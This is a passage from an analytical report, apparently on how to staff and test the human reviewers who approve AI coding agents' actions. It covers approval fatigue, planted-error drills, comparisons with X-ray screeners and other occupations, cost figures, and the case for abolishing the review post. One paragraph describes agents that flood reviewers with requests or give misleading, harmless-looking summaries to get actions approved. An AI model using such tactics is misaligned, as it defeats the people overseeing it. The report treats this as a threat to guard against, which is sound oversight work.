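| One or two people do most of the blocking | They get harder flags | Give several reviewers the same flags |
| Approvals rise as the agents' summaries become shorter or more confident | The summaries have improved | Show the same actions with plain summaries |
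| Nobody has stopped an agent for months | There was no need | Run a drill |

People with many requests to answer often approve whole classes of action. Eighty of the 290 reports on file handling involved users who had switched on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its programming agent, had created a rule allowing some commands without approval. These people were approving actions in the middle of their own work, so full-time reviewers may behave differently.

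The company should decide in advance what to do when a warning sign is confirmed. For example, if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted errors in a week, it could halve the number of agents until the rate recovers. It should not wait for an accident. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that reviewers can be overwhelmed long before any particular failure gets through. Punishing individual reviewers for low scores could lead them to block everything doubtful.

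### How far the older evidence transfers

These ratings are judgements, since none of the older studies tested AI reviewers.

| Decision | Occupation | How well it transfers | Where the analogy breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per person, planted errors | X-ray screeners | Well for a busy queue | A weapon is somewhere in the image, but an agent's mistake may not appear in the flag |
| Bursts and quiet hours | Plant operators | Well | Most plant faults follow known physics, while agents can fail in new ways |
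| Agents per watcher | CCTV operators | Moderately | An operator can often understand a picture at a glance, but someone has to read an agent's log |
| Night work | Air traffic controllers | Very well for sleep, less well for length of stint | Controllers also talk to pilots and plan routes |
| Watching alone | Ship's officers | Moderately | A company can pause an agent far more easily than a crew can stop a ship |
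| Authority, blame and trust | Safety drivers | Well for blame, poorly for strain | A reviewer at a desk does not risk being hurt |
| Pay and turnover | X-ray screeners | Well for the direction of the effect, poorly for its size | Reviewers with technical skills may have better alternatives |

The evidence on sleep transfers best to watching AI systems because it depends more on the human body than on what is on the screen. The evidence on detection is less secure, partly because an AI system may change every month. In the 12 weeks a reviewer needs to collect 100 planted errors, the company might install three new versions of the agent, each with different faults. The team sees 36 planted errors a day, so it can collect 100 in three days. The company should use the team's score to judge each new version, and individual scores only to compare people over longer periods.

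Hidden faults are a harder problem because the reviewer may see only the agent's own summary, which may be designed to mislead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that would wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. Reviewers should see the proposed change itself, and the company should also check a random sample of the actions that nobody flagged. If it checks 300 and all are harmless, it can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of unflagged actions are harmful. With 100,000 unflagged actions a day, that could still mean almost 1,000 harmful ones daily.

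The agents can also produce more than any staff can review. If flags increase by 10 percent a month, they will rise from 600 a shift to almost 1,900 in a year. The post would then need ten seats and about 86 people, including trainees. Airports also face this problem when passenger numbers rise, but a company can triple its agents' output just by changing a setting. It should therefore run only as many agents as its qualified reviewers can cover.

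### The case for abolishing the post

Even a well-staffed post may catch too little to justify its cost. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6 percent of the time, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers blocked six of the 116 commands that the automatic check allowed, so adding their decisions to the check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

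Testers also did worse in longer sessions. They blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The drop is still worrying for a post where each reviewer handles 100 flags a shift. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

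The cost strengthens the case for abolition. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a software executive's article in The Business Times, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. If the invented company's reviewers stop 50 harmful actions a year that an automatic check would miss, the company pays about $84,000 to stop each one.

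Supporters of human review can reply that Anthropic was testing its own product, and that its testers were writing code in an artificial environment, not working as trained reviewers. The article does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the software each blocked. Software that blocked everything would have caught every dangerous command but would have been useless. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A bank may also need a human checkpoint for audit or accountability, even if reviewers rarely intervene.

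These replies justify keeping some human review, but not 600 quick approvals a shift. Microsoft has argued that software should send people only uncertain or high-impact actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*. If an automatic check handled 540 of the 600 flags, reviewers in the same four seats could spend 20 minutes on each of the other 60. They could also review an agent's whole plan before the agent starts work. Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual requests, though some probably rejected plans because they wanted a different result rather than because they saw a danger.

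The company could test this arrangement for three months by planting errors that the automatic check is known to miss. If reviewers still catch hardly any of them after getting more time and better information, the company should close the post, because keeping it would mainly provide someone to blame. Closing it does not make the agents safer, so the company should also stop them from taking any action whose harm it could not accept or reverse.

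The quiet post is easier to abolish. Most of its six flags a day can probably wait until a reviewer is at work, and the software can refuse the rest. The company needs someone awake all night only if both waiting and refusing would cause serious harm, and in that case it should pay for the pair.
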